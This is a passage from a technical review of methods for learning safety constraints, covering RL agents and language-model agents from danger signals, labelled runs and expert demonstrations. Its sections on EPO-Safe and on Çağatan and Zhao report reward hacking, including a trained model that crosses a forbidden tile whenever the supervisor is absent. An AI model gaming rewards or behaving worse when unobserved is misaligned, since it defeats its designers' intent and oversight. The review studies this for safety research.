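Low and colleagues compared TraCeS with RLSF on eight tasks with a true cost limit of 25. TraCeS kept its average cost below the limit on all eight without being given the limit, while RLSF was given it and met it on seven. TraCeS also earned more reward on six tasks and needed fewer labelled runs on six. But both methods received a verdict every 20 steps and started with a network trained on existing data. The comparison may also be unfair to RLSF, because a "safe" verdict in these tests could cover a run with up to 25 unsafe steps, which contradicts RLSF's assumption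 about what the verdict means.

In a small additional test, a person judged whether a simulated robot fell over within 150 steps. With 100 labelled runs per seed, TraCeS had fewer violations than RLSF. (A seed is one repetition of an experiment with its own random numbers.)

### Language models that write the rule in words

RLSF and TraCeS store what they learn in the weights of a neural network, where a person cannot easily read it. A large language model, which is a system trained to predict and produce text, can write its conclusion as a sentence. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Víctor Gallego describes a method of this kind called EPO-Safe. The model's weights never change. The only thing that changes is a short text called the specification, which starts as "Navigate to the target efficiently." Each round has four stages:

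1. **Plan.** The model reads a description of the grid and the current specification, then writes a complete sequence of moves.
2. **Receive warnings.** The environment executes the plan. The model learns its reward and which steps were dangerous, but not why.
3. **Reflect.** After three episodes, the model compares the plans that triggered warnings with those that did not, and proposes explanations.
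4. **Rewrite.** The model replaces the specification with a new one of at most ten rules. It remembers nothing else from earlier rounds.

Gallego tested EPO-Safe on five of the AI Safety Gridworlds, small environments that pair a visible reward with a hidden score for what the designer wanted. He ran each test with three seeds, for three rounds of three episodes each. He used two models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For comparison, a "reward-only" agent went through the same rounds without real warnings, and another agent kept the initial specification throughout. The table gives the median hidden score in the final round, with Claude first and Gemini second.

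| Grid | What triggers a warning | EPO-Safe | Reward-only | Fixed specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Side Effects** | pushing a box into a corner for good | 43 / 43 | 35 / 35 | 38 / 35 |
| **Off Switch** | pressing a button that disables the off switch | 42 / 14 | 38 / 14 | 38 / 14 |
| **Absent Supervisor** | crossing a forbidden tile while nobody is watching | 25 / 41 | 17 / 41 | 17 / 17 |
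| **Boat Race** | going round the track the wrong way | 20 / 20 | −10 / 12 | 20 / 20 |
| **Whisky & Gold** | taking an item that scrambles later moves | 44 / 44 | 44 / 44 | −4 / −4 |

A fixed prompt that told the model to reason step by step gave almost the same scores as the fixed specification.

The most convincing result comes from the Side Effects environment, where a box blocks the direct way to the goal and pushing it down into a corner is irreversible. After one round, Claude had written that cells like the box's were "directionally hazardous", meaning dangerous to enter from the north but safe from the west. It then took a two-step detour. Both models learned to do this, but only when they received warnings.

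The warnings mattered less in other environments. In Boat Race, the models went the right way without any feedback. In Whisky & Gold, they learned to leave the item alone from the visible reward alone. In Off Switch, Gemini's median was the same with and without warnings.

In Absent Supervisor, Claude's median score in Gallego's results is 25, with seeds ranging from 17 to 41, although he writes that both models reached 41. He also reports a median of zero warnings for Claude, but warnings are a poor measure of safety in this grid because they occur only if the hidden score falls below the visible reward. When the supervisor is present, the visible reward already includes the penalty, so crossing the tile produces no warning. With the fixed specification, one of Claude's seeds scored 17, the score of the unsafe route, with no warnings.

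Gallego also tried giving the model feedback on whole episodes instead of individual steps. In the three grids he compared, the final behaviour was just as safe, although learning sometimes took a round longer. The prompt gives the number of warnings, which is more information than the one bit per episode he describes. In five text scenarios with similar hazards, such as a database migration with a fast but destructive option, both models finished with no warnings.

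The written rules are easy to check, but they describe particular cells more than the underlying hazard. The rule "Entering from the north is dangerous" is correct on this map, but on another map a push from the west could trap the box, and following the rule would then lead to the wrong move. Gallego acknowledges that the specifications cover only failures the agent has experienced.

### Why reflecting on reward made some behaviour worse

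Gallego concludes that reflection on reward alone degrades safety. This happens in Side Effects because the unsafe route earns a visible reward of 45 and the detour earns 43, which gives a model that sees only reward an incentive to keep the unsafe route. One reward-only specification read "Never move away from the goal's direction", which rules out the detour before the agent has tried it. Since the model reads the specification in every later round, an early mistake like this can last.

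In Boat Race, Claude began with safe laps and a hidden score of 20, but after two rounds of reflection it was going the wrong way and its hidden score was −10. The visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so the new plan was worse on both measures. Gallego calls this reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose, but the model had not found a loophole that raised its reward.

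Every episode summary given to the reward-only agent contained the line "No safety warnings", even when the agent had done something dangerous, and the reflection prompt included a question about which episodes had triggered warnings. The experiment therefore tested false reassurance as well as the lack of a safety signal. Reflection on reward also raised the hidden score in Whisky & Gold from −4 to 44. The results support the narrower conclusion that this kind of reflection can be harmful, especially when the unsafe route earns more reward.

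Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, provide clearer evidence that a visible reward can entrench an unsafe shortcut. They used reinforcement learning to train smaller language models on the visible reward in four of the grids. In Absent Supervisor, a model with 7 billion parameters started at −50 or below on both measures. In two of three training runs, its visible reward rose to about 25 but its hidden score rose only to about 10, which opened a gap between them. The model soon found that the short path over the forbidden tile earned a high visible reward whenever the supervisor was away, and training reinforced that path before the model had tried the safe one. In a separate test, prompts that encouraged exploration delayed this outcome but did not prevent it.

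### False warnings

A real monitor will sometimes raise a false alarm. Gallego simulated this by adding spurious warnings to harmless steps with a fixed probability, and told Claude that warnings might be noisy. With false alarms on 50% of harmless steps, the hidden score fell by an average of 15% across the five grids, and by 59% in Absent Supervisor.

These percentages understate the damage. In Absent Supervisor, the score fell from 41 to 17, the score for crossing the forbidden tile. In Side Effects, it fell only 19%, from 43 to 35, but 35 is the score for pushing the box straight into the corner. Gallego calls this policy partially safe, but the agents that never learned the rule got the same score. Most of the hidden score comes from reaching the goal, so an agent can keep most of its points while breaking the constraint completely.

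The average also includes two grids, Boat Race and Whisky & Gold, in which Claude could behave safely without warnings. Noise destroyed the learned rule in two of the other three, so only the rule about the off switch both depended on warnings and survived the noise.

In Boat Race, performance collapsed when 5% of harmless steps had false alarms but, oddly, recovered at higher false-alarm rates. Gallego suggests that a few false alarms mislead the model, while many prompt it to look for patterns. With so few seeds, the result could also be chance. He did not test missed dangers, which he expects to be more harmful because they give the model nothing to investigate.

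### Whether the warning already contains the rule

One objection to this approach is that somebody has to produce the verdicts, and a designer who can build a monitor that detects every dangerous action could give the monitor's rule to the agent directly.

Gallego replies that recognising danger is easier than explaining it. A reviewer only has to answer a narrow question about each action, whereas a specification must cover causes, priorities and what the agent should do instead. A person might see that pushing a box caused a problem without being able to say that the direction of approach mattered.

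The reply is plausible for people, but his experiments only partly support it. In Off Switch, the monitor warns when the agent steps on the button, and the model learns to avoid the button. In Whisky & Gold, the monitor detects that the agent has taken the item, and the model learns not to take it. In both grids, the programmer had already written the rule when building the monitor. The model adds more in Side Effects, where the monitor detects a penalty for the box's position and the model learns a safe way past the box.

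Chirra and colleagues give another answer, that a known cost function can take too much computation to evaluate all the time. In a detailed driving simulator, for example, the cost may depend on every nearby vehicle and pedestrian. A system could compute it for selected runs, and the agent could learn a faster approximation from those verdicts. This argument holds even if the designer can write the rule.

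The best test would use evaluators who can recognise a danger but cannot define it. The person in the TraCeS study judged whether a robot had fallen over, which is easy to define.

### What the models already know

EPO-Safe typically found a safe plan within one or two rounds, while RLSF needed hundreds or thousands of verdicts. The tasks are very different, but much of the speed probably comes from the language model's training. Its training data covered grids, boxes and hazards, and may have covered these environments too, since they date from 2017.

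Çağatan and Zhao tried to limit this advantage. Their prompts showed the grid, the agent's symbol and the available moves, but did not mention the goal, the rewards or any danger. They tested two of OpenAI's GPT models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models on all nine AI Safety Gridworlds. The models still recognised a good deal. For example, they took the letter L to mean lava, and one Qwen model completed laps in Boat Race without being told it was a race. All four models nearly solved Whisky Gold without being given any warnings.

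In contrast to that last result, Gallego's fixed-specification agents kept taking the harmful item. His prompt listed a reward of +5 for it, which may explain the difference. His agents also had to commit to a whole plan in advance, while Çağatan and Zhao's agents chose one move at a time.

Prior knowledge did not reveal every constraint. In Absent Supervisor, all four models preferred the short path, which crosses the forbidden tile, and their hidden scores ranged from 0.4 to 13.4 out of about 40. Nothing in the grid indicated that the tile was forbidden even when nobody was watching. Gallego's agents with a fixed specification mostly failed there too, despite having a full description of how the grid worked. This suggests that models learn the missing fact from the warnings, and that prior knowledge helps them turn a few warnings into a rule.

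The description of the grid also matters. Gallego found that with minimal prompts, his agents could not think of alternative routes, which made the warnings useless. Nobody has run EPO-Safe with the descriptions withheld. The two studies also used different models, so comparing them cannot show how much of the speed comes from each source. A more direct test would use invented symbols and unfamiliar mechanics, such as a grid where lava is harmless and carpet is dangerous.

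Çağatan and Zhao also found that a model can get a good hidden score by accident, without understanding the constraint. In the off-switch grid, one Qwen model got a nearly perfect score of 41 because it never tried to avoid being shut down. Its written reasoning shows that it had mistaken the interruption tile, marked I, for an item to collect.

### Revising rules that already exist

An organisation that deploys a language-model agent usually has some safety rules already, but they block harmless actions or miss dangerous ones. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOSPEC*, use verdicts to repair such rules. Their system, AutoSpec, describes each action with predicates, which are true-or-false statements such as "this deletes files" or "this reads credentials". Predicates play the same role as safety propositions in a grid. Each rule combines several predicates, and AutoSpec treats a recorded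 run as unsafe if any rule applies to any action in it.

People label the recorded runs as safe or unsafe, and AutoSpec collects the cases where the rules conflict with these labels. A false alarm means a rule is too broad, while a miss means the rules are too narrow. AutoSpec then uses inductive logic programming, a technique for learning logical rules from examples, to find the smallest combination of predicates that separates the misses from the false alarms. It uses this combination to generate possible edits, which can add a condition or an exception to a rule, remove a condition, or add a new rule. AutoSpec tests the edits on the labelled runs, keeps the best one and repeats until nothing improves or it reaches a preset target or limit.

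In an example from Ma and colleagues, a rule that blocks every network call wrongly flags nine harmless scripts that fetch software packages, so AutoSpec adds an exception for package managers. AutoSpec then finds a script that steals credentials through a channel the rule does not cover, and adds a second rule against reading credentials and contacting an outside host. As in RLSF, each label applies to a whole run, but AutoSpec considers at most 24 predicates in each domain, so a label has far fewer possible explanations.

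The tests of AutoSpec covered 191 runs of agents that execute code and 100 runs of simulated household robots. The results are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe runs detected). The original expert rules scored 0.70 for code, where they raised many false alarms, and 0.49 for robots, where they missed two thirds of the unsafe runs. AutoSpec increased the scores to 0.98 for code and 0.93 for robots.

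Ma and colleagues describe those figures as results on held-out data, but the figures match the scores on the data used to refine the rules. The robot results also cover all 52 unsafe runs in the dataset, which leaves none for a separate test. In a second, more reliable experiment, AutoSpec learned from 70% of the tasks and scored 0.96 for code and 0.84 for robots on the rest. In the robot tasks, a fifth of its alarms were false and it missed one unsafe run in nine. This is still far better than the original rules, but not clearly better than a language model that classified runs after seeing ten examples, which scored 0.88 for robots on a different selection of runs.

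AutoSpec's advantage over such a classifier is that people can correct it more easily. Ten practitioners rated how easily they could modify each system, and gave AutoSpec's rules 4.8 out of 5 and the classifier 2.7. Easy correction matters because the hazards change as agents gain new tools. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* that safe agents may need defences that keep evolving.

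However, AutoSpec can only combine predicates that somebody has already written. If no predicate describes wet wheels, AutoSpec cannot edit the rules to forbid crossing the carpet with them. Ma and colleagues suggest using the mistakes that remain after the final round to find where a new predicate is needed, but a person still has to write it.

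## Inferring constraints from what experts avoid

An expert who respects a constraint sometimes gives up reward to do so. In the small grid with lava, water and carpet, if an expert who wants to reach A4 quickly takes the seven-move route along row C, something on the shorter routes is probably forbidden. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik et al., 2020) illustrates this with two bridges. The lower bridge is quicker, but in the real world there is a lion on it. The simulator has no lion, so an agent trained there takes the lower bridge. If the agent has a record of an expert going the long way over the upper bridge, it can infer that the lower one is forbidden without knowing why.

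Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) automates this inference. The learner has the expert's demonstrations, the reward function and a nominal environment, which is a copy of the real environment without the constraint. Anwar and colleagues argue that designers can often supply the reward, because the main task is easy to write down and the hard part is listing what the agent must not do.

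### How likely an expert is to take each route

Real experts do not always choose the best route, so the learner needs a model of how often they choose each one. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the maximum-entropy model. It gives a permitted trajectory ξ with total reward R(ξ) the probability

P(ξ) = exp(β × R(ξ)) / Z

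and gives a forbidden trajectory a probability of zero. Z is the sum of exp(β × R) over all permitted trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β describes how closely the expert pursues reward. At β = 0 the expert chooses at random, and as β grows the expert approaches perfection. The name refers to the fact that this is the most spread-out distribution with a given average reward, so it assumes as little as possible about the expert's other habits. The formula is exact only in deterministic environments.

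Suppose two routes lead from a start to a goal, one of 4 steps and one of 6, with a reward of −1 per step and β = 1. If both are permitted, Z is exp(−4) + exp(−6), or about 0.0208, and the expert takes the short route with probability 0.881 and the long route with probability 0.119. If one route is forbidden, the expert takes the other with probability 1.

| Five demonstrations | Probability if both routes are permitted | Probability if the unused route is forbidden | Factor in favour of a ban |
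|---|---|---|---|
| **All on the long route** | 0.000024 | 1 | about 41,500 |
| **All on the short route** | 0.53 | 1 | 1.9 |

Five demonstrations on the long route are strong evidence that the short route is forbidden. If all five take the short route instead, the likelihood still mildly favours a ban on the long route, although we would expect an expert trying to save time to take the short route even without a ban.

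This bias comes from the likelihood itself. For N demonstrations that all respect a constraint C, the likelihood is

P(demonstrations | C) = exp(β × total reward of the demonstrations) / Z(C)ᴺ

The demonstrations and their rewards are given, so C affects only Z. Forbidding a trajectory that no demonstration uses removes a term from Z, which lowers Z and raises the likelihood. A constraint that any demonstration breaks has a likelihood of zero. Scobee and Sastry conclude that the best constraint is the one that removes the most probability from the unconstrained model without ruling out any demonstration. In the example, banning the short route removes 0.881 of the probability, and banning the long route removes 0.119. They acknowledge that if the learner can choose any constraint, the best choice is always to forbid everything the expert did not do.

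Their derivation treats all constraints as equally likely in advance. A designer who expects most routes to be harmless could instead assign a lower prior probability to each ban. If a ban on the unused route has a prior probability of 10%, then by Bayes' rule, five demonstrations on the short route raise it to only 17%, while five on the long route raise it to 99.98%.

The result also depends on β. With β = 0.1, the modelled expert chooses almost at random. Five demonstrations on the short route then favour the false ban by a factor of 20, and five on the long route favour the true ban by a factor of only 54. More data will correct a false ban if the real expert is as erratic as modelled. With β = 1 and both routes permitted, such an expert has a 92% chance of taking the long route at least once in 20 runs, and a single run on it rules out the ban. But a perfect expert would never take the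 long route, and the factor in favour of the false ban would rise to about 13 after 20 runs.

### Adding one constraint at a time

To avoid forbidding everything unused, Scobee and Sastry build the constraint from small pieces. Each candidate forbids a single state, a single action or a single feature, which is a property of a step, much like a safety proposition. Their greedy algorithm repeats these steps:

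1. For every candidate, compute the probability that a trajectory in the current model would break it at least once.
2. Discard the candidates that any demonstration breaks.
3. Select the remaining candidate with the highest probability.
4. Compute how much closer the model's predictions would come to the demonstrations if this constraint were added.
5. Stop if the improvement is no greater than a set threshold. Otherwise, add the constraint to the model and start again.

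Step 4 uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ P_D(ξ) log( P_D(ξ) / P_M(ξ) ), where P_D(ξ) is the share of demonstrations that follow trajectory ξ and P_M(ξ) is the model's probability for it. The divergence is zero if the two distributions match. Scobee and Sastry use it instead of the likelihood because the likelihood depends on the number of demonstrations.

Greedily choosing constraints one at a time can miss the best combination. Scobee and Sastry prove that two constraints chosen this way remove at least 75% as much probability as the best pair. This guarantee falls towards 63% as the number of constraints grows.

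The stopping rule may not reject the false constraint in the two-route example. If all the demonstrations take the short route, the divergence is log(1/0.881), or 0.127, and banning the long route reduces it to zero. The algorithm would accept this ban at a threshold of 0.1, which Scobee and Sastry recommend for their own grid. At 0.2, it would reject the ban and still accept a true ban on the short route, which reduces the divergence by 2.13. But a suitable threshold depends on the map. If the routes took 4 and 5 steps, the false ban would reduce the divergence by 0.31, and the algorithm would accept it even at 0.2.

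Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a 9 by 9 grid with constraints on states, actions and features. With 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, it found a true constraint of each kind, but not all of the constraints. For example, it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal lay to the right and an expert would hardly ever make that move anyway. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model matched the data closely but many of its constraints were false, so a close match to the expert's behaviour is poor evidence that the algorithm has recovered the true constraints.

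In a second test, Scobee and Sastry divided a floor into one-foot cells and had 16 volunteers walk around an obstacle on it. The algorithm used a nominal reward learned from people crossing the same space without the obstacle. It detected an obstacle in the middle, but marked only some of the obstacle's cells and added three false constraints elsewhere. A lower threshold could have found more of the obstacle at the risk of more false constraints. The algorithm also needs every demonstration to be safe, because a single step onto an obstacle cell would remove that cell from the candidate constraints.

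Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, instead look for every cost function that explains the expert's behaviour with as few forbidden actions as possible. If an action the expert never takes would earn more than the expert's own policy, they infer that it is forbidden. If it would earn less, the expert had no reason to take it, so they leave it out of the constraint. The long route would therefore remain permitted however many demonstrations took the short one. When an unused route would earn the same reward, their informal account forbids it but their formal conditions do not. The formal version is the safer inference, because the expert may simply have picked one of two equal routes. The rule also assumes that the expert is optimal, so if an expert took the long route by mistake, the learner would wrongly forbid the short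 one.

### Learning the constraint with a neural network

The greedy algorithm has to list every candidate and know the transition probabilities, which is impractical for a robot with continuous positions and speeds. Anwar and colleagues replace the list with a neural network ζ(s, a), which outputs a number near 1 for a permitted step and near 0 for a forbidden one. The product of these numbers along a trajectory replaces the strict distinction between permitted and forbidden trajectories in the maximum-entropy model. To increase the likelihood, they adjust the network in the direction

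(average of ∇ log ζ over the expert's runs) − (average of ∇ log ζ over the agent's runs)

where ∇ log ζ is the change in the network's weights that most quickly raises log ζ for a run. Each update therefore makes the expert's steps look more permitted and the agent's steps look less so. On steps that the two share, the effects tend to cancel.

Training alternates between updating the agent and updating the constraint. In the small grid, the agent would begin with the three-move route through the lava. The expert never goes there, so the network lowers its output for that route. The agent then tries a route through row B, and if the expert never uses that route either, the network also learns to treat it as forbidden. Once the agent follows row C, as the expert does, the constraint needs no further correction.

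Anwar and colleagues add a term that pulls the outputs towards 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible. Retraining the agent after every small change to the network would be slow, so they reuse runs from an earlier policy and weight each step by the ratio of the network's new output to its old one. They stop reusing the runs once the policies might differ too much. On a simulated running robot, removing either the weighting or the early stopping hurt performance.

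The experiments compare neural ICRL with two simpler methods. One trains a classifier to separate the expert's runs from those of an unconstrained agent. The other adapts GAIL, a well-known imitation method, and adds log ζ to the reward. In a small grid, the agent should circle a track clockwise but can get more reward by stepping back and forth on a rewarded tile. In the other two tasks, the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Ant can move backwards more easily than forwards, but the constraint forbids going further back than x = −3. Neural ICRL and the GAIL variant both matched the expert in all three tasks, while the classifier did much worse.

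The GAIL variant failed when Anwar and colleagues transferred the constraints learned from Ant to two new robots, an Ant with two disabled legs and a point robot that earns reward by moving in a circle. Both robots reached expert-level reward with the constraint from neural ICRL. With constraints from the other two methods, including the GAIL variant, the robots never broke the rule but earned less reward than an agent that ignored the constraint. Anwar and colleagues infer that these constraints forbade too much. The violation rate alone could not reveal this problem, because a robot that hardly moves also has no violations. The positive result is encouraging but covers only one simple boundary. For the point robot, Anwar and colleagues also retrained the constraint on position alone, so they had chosen the relevant variables for the network.

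### One constraint across several tasks

An expert who performs only one task leaves most of the environment unvisited, so the learner has no direct evidence that the unvisited parts are safe. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy et al., 2023) addresses this by combining demonstrations of tasks that have different rewards but share the same constraint.

Suppose the small grid forbids lava and water but permits carpet. An expert who walks along row C to A4 never visits A2, A3, B2 or B3. Forbidding all four cells would explain this behaviour perfectly, but the learner's agent could then never reach a goal at A3. A second expert who has to reach A3 goes along row C to C3 and then up across the carpet, which takes six moves instead of the two through the lava. This second demonstration shows that B3 and A3 are permitted, so only the lava at A2 and the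 water at B2 could still be forbidden.

Kim and colleagues describe the learning process as a game between a policy player and a constraint player. With several tasks, there is one policy player for each. J(π, f) is the expected total of a function f over a run of policy π, rₖ is the reward for task k, and πₖᴱ is the expert's policy. Each round has two parts:

- For every task k, the policy player finds the policy πₖ that maximises J(πₖ, rₖ) while keeping the cost J(πₖ, c) within the limit.
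- The constraint player chooses a new cost function c that makes the sum of J(πₖ, c) − J(πₖᴱ, c) over all tasks as large as possible, averaged over the policies trained so far.

The constraint player thus looks for a cost that the agents incur and the experts do not. It must choose one cost function for all the tasks, so forbidding a cell that any expert uses counts against it. For a single task with a safe but not necessarily optimal expert, Kim and colleagues prove that one of the resulting policies earns at least as much reward as the expert, and that its excess violation of the true constraint shrinks towards zero with more rounds.

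This guarantee covers the learner's behaviour, not whether it has found the true constraint. Kim and colleagues give a much stronger condition for finding the constraint, which is to have as many distinct, optimal expert policies as there are state-action pairs, with none a mixture of the others. The small grid has 12 cells and four moves, so it would need 48 policies. They call full recovery a "red herring" in realistic problems and give a weaker guarantee instead. If the tasks are drawn at random from a distribution and the learner sees enough of them, its agents will be nearly as safe and successful as the experts on average over new tasks. The number of tasks needed grows with the square of the length of a run, but only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints.

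Their main experiment uses AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze. They made the walls permeable and assigned a cost of 1 to each step inside a wall. The learner trained without the real maze and had to infer the walls from demonstrations of ten tasks, each with a different goal on the right-hand side.

When trained on demonstrations of one task, the network learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Kim and colleagues also trained a separate network on each of the ten tasks, but neither averaging the results nor taking the highest cost at each point worked. One network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze. The agents matched the experts' reward and violations after one round, but the walls took more rounds to appear. Good behaviour also came before an accurate constraint in the other experiments. The evidence for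 recovery is mainly a visual comparison of the learned and true walls in one maze.

A single task can be enough if the learner already knows the form of the constraint. In two other tests, the Ant robot had to stay below a speed limit and on one side of a diagonal line, respectively. Kim and colleagues restricted the learned constraint to a linear function of speed in the first test and of position in the second. After ten rounds, its error was 0.006 for speed and rounded to 0.000 for position. In the maze, the learner could place walls anywhere, so it needed demonstrations that covered more of the space.

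### When failure is already unavoidable

Even unlimited demonstrations may not reveal the rule the expert had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that under ideal conditions ICRL learns the backward reachable tube rather than the failure set. The failure set contains the states where the constraint is already broken. The tube also contains every state from which even the best actions cannot guarantee avoiding failure.

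Suppose one cell of a grid is covered in ice, and an agent that steps on it always slides into lava. The rule forbids only lava, but no safe expert will step on the ice. A ban on lava therefore rules out the same routes to the goal as a ban on both lava and ice, so demonstrations cannot distinguish the two bans. Scobee and Sastry's method cannot distinguish them either, because it automatically forbids any action that leads to a state with no permitted way out.

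The proof by Qadri and colleagues has two parts. They show that an expert who avoids the failure set and an expert who avoids the whole tube have the same optimal policies, since any path into the tube ends in failure. They then consider a learner that starts with no constraint and visits every state with some probability. The ideal classifier gives each state the score

log( frequency of the learner's visits / frequency of the expert's visits )

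The expert never enters the tube, so the score there is infinite. The score is finite everywhere else if the expert has a nonzero probability of visiting every safe state. This condition is more realistic when the demonstrations cover several tasks, but where it fails, the learner will also forbid safe states that no expert visited.

To test the result, Qadri and colleagues simulated a car that had to get past a circular obstacle while disturbances pushed it off course. An agile version could change its speed and direction more than twice as sharply as a clumsy version. The researchers applied Kim and colleagues' method to demonstrations with about 200 pairs of start and goal positions, and computed the true tubes with a numerical solver. The clumsy car had a larger tube, and for both cars the learned constraint resembled the tube. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to parts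 of the space that the experts rarely visited. The experiment covers only one obstacle and one type of vehicle, so the general claim depends mostly on the proof.

The difference is easy to miss because many test environments use agile agents. In the small grid, the agent can turn back from any cell, so the tube contains only the forbidden cells. Results from such a grid therefore cannot show whether an algorithm has learned the rule or the tube.

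The difference between the tube and the failure set matters when a constraint learned from one robot is applied to another. A robot with spiked wheels could cross the ice safely, but a constraint learned from ordinary robots would forbid it. Since the tube always contains the failure set, a perfectly learned tube reduces the new robot's reward but not its safety, though it may leave no way to complete the task. A constraint learned from a very agile robot is close to the true rule, and a clumsier robot can work out for itself which states it needs to avoid.

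Qadri and colleagues also expect excess caution when the constraint moves from a moderately agile car to a clumsier one, but this does not follow from their definitions. If the clumsier car has the same dynamics and only weaker controls, any state that makes failure inevitable for the agile car also makes it inevitable for the clumsier one. The learned constraint therefore rules out only states that the clumsier car must already avoid to stay safe indefinitely.

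The paper suggests collecting demonstrations from systems with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only the states that all of them forbid. The ice would then no longer be forbidden if one expert had spiked wheels. The paper also suggests learning from features that do not depend on the dynamics. It leaves both ideas to future work.

The tube may be more useful than the rule for an agent that will keep the same body, because the tube shows where the agent should turn back. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses the tube to train a safety filter, which changes an action only when the action would lead into the tube. On four simulated systems, including a pendulum and a quadrotor, these filters outperformed two earlier methods of learning from demonstrations and did about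 as well as filters trained with the true safety labels.

### Whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is enough

ICRL is slow because it nests one problem inside another. The outer loop chooses a cost function c. For each c, the inner loop solves a constrained problem by adjusting a penalty weight λ while training a policy on the reward r − λc. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the weight is unnecessary because the learner can choose a cost function that is already large enough. Removing the weight leaves ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that is high for the expert and low for other policies. The only difference is that the known reward r stays fixed and the learner adds a penalty to it.

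They prove that the two problems are equivalent if multiplying any allowed cost function by a positive number gives another allowed cost function. A network whose output must lie between 0 and 1, like the one by Anwar and colleagues, does not meet this condition. Hugessen and colleagues therefore use an output with no upper limit and discourage the network from assigning costs to the expert's own steps. Without the upper limit, the proof by Kim and colleagues that the violations shrink no longer applies, although Hugessen and colleagues point out that it often does not apply to large neural networks anyway.

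They compared the simpler method with an existing implementation of neural ICRL on five simulated robots with mainly position constraints, using five seeds each. They measured the share of episodes with a violation and the reward earned before the first violation. A basic version of the simpler method had fewer violations by most measures and usually earned more reward, though the reward gain was not always statistically significant. A version with several training refinements earned significantly more reward overall. On three of the five robots, at least one version of the simpler method clearly earned more reward than neural ICRL, with a similar violation rate. The results on the other two were inconclusive.

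Hugessen and colleagues also used demonstration sets for HalfCheetah in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the runs broke the constraint. Both methods still kept violations near zero. The simpler method earned more reward, but the difference was significant only at 20%. These networks can evidently tolerate many bad demonstrations, whereas a single bad demonstration can make the greedy algorithm by Scobee and Sastry fail.

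The comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty weight, because the two methods used different reinforcement learning algorithms to train their policies. When Hugessen and colleagues tried to rebuild neural ICRL with their own algorithm, their version performed poorly. They conclude that inverse reinforcement learning can compete with ICRL, not that it is always better.

There is also a theoretical objection. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) proves that in some constrained problems, any reward that inverse reinforcement learning can infer may have unsafe optimal policies. The small grid with a water limit of 0.5 is an example, because no fixed penalty makes the safe mixture of the two routes the only optimal policy. The objection is weaker against Hugessen and colleagues' method, which also rewards randomness in the policy and so does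 not treat all mixtures of the routes as equal. The objection does not apply to a hard ban on water, because a large enough penalty will enforce the ban.

The same paper proves that a single penalty for several tasks may not exist, even when the rewards are known. Kim and colleagues reply that this result does not apply to their method because it scales the learned cost separately for each task. Hugessen and colleagues likewise say that a new task needs a new weight, and that their learned cost transfers as well as any other once it has that weight.

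Their main experiments do not test that claim, and a result from Anwar and colleagues is a reason for caution. The GAIL variant in that study, which also added a learned penalty to the known reward, matched the expert on the original robots and failed only when its constraint was transferred to new ones. Adjusting the penalty's weight would not fix a constraint that forbids the wrong states.

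## Inferring constraints without a known reward or unsafe data

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning usually requires the expert's reward function and an environment where the agent can try forbidden behaviour while it learns. Designers often lack one or the other. Recordings of city traffic show how people drive, but not their destinations or how rushed they were. An industrial plant may have no simulator, and its operators would not let a partly trained controller experiment on the plant itself. Several methods work without the reward or without unsafe behaviour, but each needs something else instead.

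### Mixing safe policies

If the reward is unknown, a detour is poor evidence that the direct route is forbidden, but a safe demonstration still shows what is permitted. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, David Lindner and colleagues use only safe demonstrations. Their algorithm, CoCoRL, represents each demonstrated policy by its feature expectations, the expected discounted total of each feature over a run. In a grid, the features can be visits to each cell. CoCoRL assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of the features, with a limit on its expected total, but the weights and limits are unknown.

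Suppose one safe policy averages 0.2 visits per run to one cell and 0.6 to another, and a second safe policy averages 0.6 and 0.2. An agent that tosses a coin before each run to choose between them averages 0.4 visits to each cell. Whatever the weights are, the expected cost of this mixture is the average of the two policies' costs. Neither cost exceeds the limit, so the mixture is also safe.

CoCoRL does not certify (0.6, 0.6), because the hidden rule might cap total visits at 0.8. Both demonstrations total exactly 0.8, while (0.6, 0.6) totals 1.2. CoCoRL does not certify (0.2, 0.2) either, because a rule can also set a minimum. For example, if both cells were charging points, the agent might have to make at least 0.8 visits per run.

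The algorithm has three steps:

1. Estimate each policy's feature expectations by averaging over its recorded runs.
2. Compute the convex hull of these points, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. It consists of every possible mixture of the demonstrated policies.
3. Write the sides of the hull as cost limits, and solve the resulting CMDP for the new reward.

The inferred limits may differ from the true ones in number and form. Lindner and colleagues prove that every policy in the hull is safe, and that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions. If the feature expectations are estimated, the guarantee holds within a small tolerance that shrinks with more runs.

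CoCoRL therefore does not need a known reward, and it does not need the transition probabilities to infer the constraint. It does need features in which the costs are linear, and every demonstration must be safe, because a single unsafe policy would extend the hull into the unsafe region. The safety proof holds even if the demonstrations earn little reward. To reach the best safe reward, however, CoCoRL needs near-optimal demonstrations of varied tasks, and the proven bound on how many grows exponentially with the number of features. It is also very conservative about hard constraints. If the features are visits to cells, the agent is not allowed to enter any cell that no demonstrator entered.

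### How CoCoRL performed

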